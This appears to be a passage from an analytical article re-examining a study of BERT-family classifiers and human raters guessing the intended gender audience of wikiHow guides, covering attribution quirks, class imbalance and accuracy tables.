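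Some tokens may be on the lists because of quirks in the scoring. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on meaningless sequences with random labels, so that no token could be a real clue. The scores still favoured particular tokens and positions, which varied with the model, the scoring method and the seed. With ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. In the wikiHow experiment, RoBERTa's early list for women includes a comma and its revised list includes a full stop. This difference may mean nothing. But such a quirk is unlikely to pick out "makeup", "pretty", "pink" and "skirt" together.

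The comparison omits tokens that appear on both lists, so it would not show if a shared stereotypical word's score had doubled or halved. Without the scores, nobody can calculate whether stereotypical words as a group gained influence.

The last premise depends partly on the researchers' own judgement of which words are stereotypical. They may have expected the change they found, since a University of Stuttgart project description lists finding out how changes over time make guides more polarising as one of their aims. But "pink" and "pretty" are clearly stereotypical words.

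A greater difficulty is that the list also gained words that are not stereotypical. In the RoBERTa comparison, ten pronouns and group terms appear only after revision ("she", "her", "Girl", "him", "He", "he", "his", "male", "Guy" and "Boy"), and one, "Guys", appears only before. The list gained at most six stereotypical words. Some of the ten differ only in a capital letter, but the main change seems to be towards explicit gender words, which would fit Suhr and Roth's finding that gendered wording became slightly more common. The revised classifier might then use both kinds of word more than the early one, without stereotypes making up a larger share of its evidence.

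The RoBERTa comparison is a good reason to investigate further because it holds the model constant and the new words are the expected ones. A proper test would need many runs with the same settings, and would measure how much the model relies on these words by editing the guides instead of ranking tokens.

### Guesses from short passages

Fanton and colleagues also compared classifiers with people. They took 100 passages from early guides, half for each audience, and the 100 corresponding passages from the revised guides. They picked passages containing potentially relevant terms, including words that had influenced earlier classifiers, so the sample is probably richer in gendered clues than wikiHow as a whole. In at least one pair, from *Dress Cool (Guys)*, the two passages are identical.

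The raters were 84 people living in the United States, of whom 42 identified as female, 41 as male and one as non-binary. Each rated 50 passages on a scale from 1 (strongly for men) to 5 (strongly for women), and saw only one version of any passage. Every passage got 21 ratings. An average below 3 counted as "men" and an average above 3 as "women". The researchers dropped the four passages that averaged exactly 3.

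The researchers trained new classifiers on the 1,107 guides that had supplied no passages, using uncased BERT for the main comparison. The last two rows of the table are approximate. They are estimated from the published scores and shares, assuming that the remaining 196 passages were evenly divided between the audiences.

| | BERT trained on early guides | BERT trained on revised guides | Raters |
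|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, all 196 passages | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.815 |
| Macro F1, 39 development passages | 0.816 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Macro F1, 157 test passages | 0.674 | 0.673 | 0.813 |
| Share of passages labelled "women" | 72% | 58% | 59% |
| Passages for women labelled correctly | about 94% | about 79% | about 91% |
| Passages for men labelled correctly | about 50% | about 62% | about 72% |

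The classifiers matched the raters on the development passages, but the researchers had used those passages to choose the classifiers. On the other passages, the classifiers trailed by 14 points. This gap doesn't show how they compare with an ordinary reader, because each human answer pools the judgments of 21 people. In the guessing game with Dutch tweets, the crowd was right much more often than the average player. The classifiers were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on whole guides but tested on short extracts.

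The researchers used a crossed design, testing every classifier on both versions of the passages. They report that BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type, did better after training on revised guides. However, they compare each classifier's development score on its own version, which mixes the effect of the training texts with the difficulty of the passages. The table shows macro F1 on the test passages, and classifiers in the same column were tested on the same texts.

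| Model | Training guides | Early passages | Revised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | Early | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| BERT, uncased | Revised | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa | Early | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | Revised | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| DeBERTa | Early | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| DeBERTa | Revised | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Training on revised guides made almost no difference for BERT, helped DeBERTa and hurt RoBERTa on the revised passages. With 80 passages per column and one run per classifier, mixed results like these would be expected if the version of the training guides had no consistent effect on accuracy.

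Editing did change individual predictions. The six classifiers' macro F1 was 4 to 9 points lower on the other version of their training guides than on the version they had trained on. The guides and the correct answers were the same, so the classifiers must have depended partly on wording that appeared in only one version. Some of this dependence is probably memorisation of particular sentences.

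The few published errors suggest what misled the raters and the classifiers. Both got the intended reader's gender wrong for four passages, three of them written for men. Two of those three are the passages from *Deal With Wanting to Be a Woman (for Men)*. The third, from *Embarrass Your Arch Enemy (Guys)*, tells the reader not to "cry and run away", and Fanton and colleagues suggest that "cry" made the raters think of women. The fourth passage, from a guide for girls about making a new friend, calls the friend "her", and both the raters and the classifiers took the reader to be male.

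The arch-enemy passage is a small natural experiment. The early version calls the bullies "they", while the revised version has a single enemy who is "he". Raters judged the early version to be for women and the revised version for men. Both classifiers also got the revised version wrong. The raters seem to have inferred the reader's gender from the enemy's, which happened to give the right answer here.

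Some passages misled only the raters, who thought that advice to boys about skinny jeans was meant for women and that a warning to girls that nobody likes a person who stinks was meant for men. Conversely, the BERT trained on revised guides labelled a passage about body image for teenage girls as meant for men, although it contains the word "girls".

### Why the early classifier so often answers "women"

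Half of the passages are for women, so a classifier that answers "women" 72% of the time does so too often. The most obvious possible cause is the imbalance between the 993 guides for women and the 209 for men. The training set was even more uneven, because the researchers took equal numbers of passages from both audiences and left the source guides out of training. This removed more than a fifth of the guides for men, and about 85% of the remaining guides were for women.

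The effect of such a ratio follows from Bayes' rule. For a passage $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{women} \mid x)}{P(\text{men} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{women})}{P(x \mid \text{men})} \times \frac{0.85}{0.15}$$

The last factor is nearly 6. A classifier that has learned this ratio will predict "men" only if the wording is almost six times as likely in a guide for men as in a guide for women. A short passage often contains too little evidence for that, so the ratio can explain why both classifiers lean towards women.

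The choice of training guides and their labels can't by itself explain why one classifier answered "women" more often than the other, because both classifiers were trained on versions of the same guides with the same labels. The test passages don't explain the difference either. On the early test passages, the classifier trained on early versions answered "women" 77% of the time and the one trained on revised versions did so 60% of the time. On the revised passages, the figures were 72% and 57%.

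The lean may be smaller because the revised guides contain clearer clues, so a classifier trained on them would more often have enough evidence to overcome the ratio. The additional pronouns and group terms on RoBERTa's revised list fit this explanation, although the classifiers here are BERT models. But the clues could equally be stereotypical words that point to men, such as "nerd", and the smaller lean would then be a side effect of relying more on stereotypes.

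The cause could also be chance or the training settings. A classifier trained with a low learning rate or few updates may stay closer to always giving the majority answer. The paper gives the shares only for BERT, so it is unclear whether RoBERTa and DeBERTa also lean less after training on revised guides. Retraining on equal numbers of guides for women and men would directly test the role of the ratio.

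Fanton and colleagues describe the change from 72% to 58% as a decrease in bias. This is correct for the overall share, but the classifier made about as many errors as before. It mislabelled fewer passages for men and more for women, so macro F1 hardly changed.

The raters had not trained on the guides, so the ratio cannot have affected them in the same way. Their 59% is also less certain, because it is only about two standard errors above an even split. The researchers interpret it as a gender bias among the raters. It may instead reflect the passages themselves, since 11 of the 14 passages with average ratings near the midpoint were for men. Guides for men seem to contain fewer words that clearly indicate their audience, which is consistent with the lists from the earlier wikiHow classifiers.

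### Follow-up work

No replication of the experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. One would take fairly little compute, because the models are small and there are only about a thousand training guides.

The Stuttgart project ran until November 2024. Its plans also included using large language models to merge the women's and men's versions of a guide into one balanced guide for everybody. Researchers would have to check the results, because language models can write differently for women and men. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines messages that models wrote to persuade a female or a male recipient. In one example, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote requests for a charity donation. The request to a female friend praises her "generosity and compassion", while the one to a male friend opens with "As someone I respect".

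The human ratings would be useful for checking merged guides, but the midpoint of the scale may not be the right target. If raters tend to assign ambiguous advice to women, they could rate a balanced guide as slightly feminine. Fanton and colleagues recommend collecting ratings of guides written for a general audience. These ratings would show where neutral text falls on the scale.
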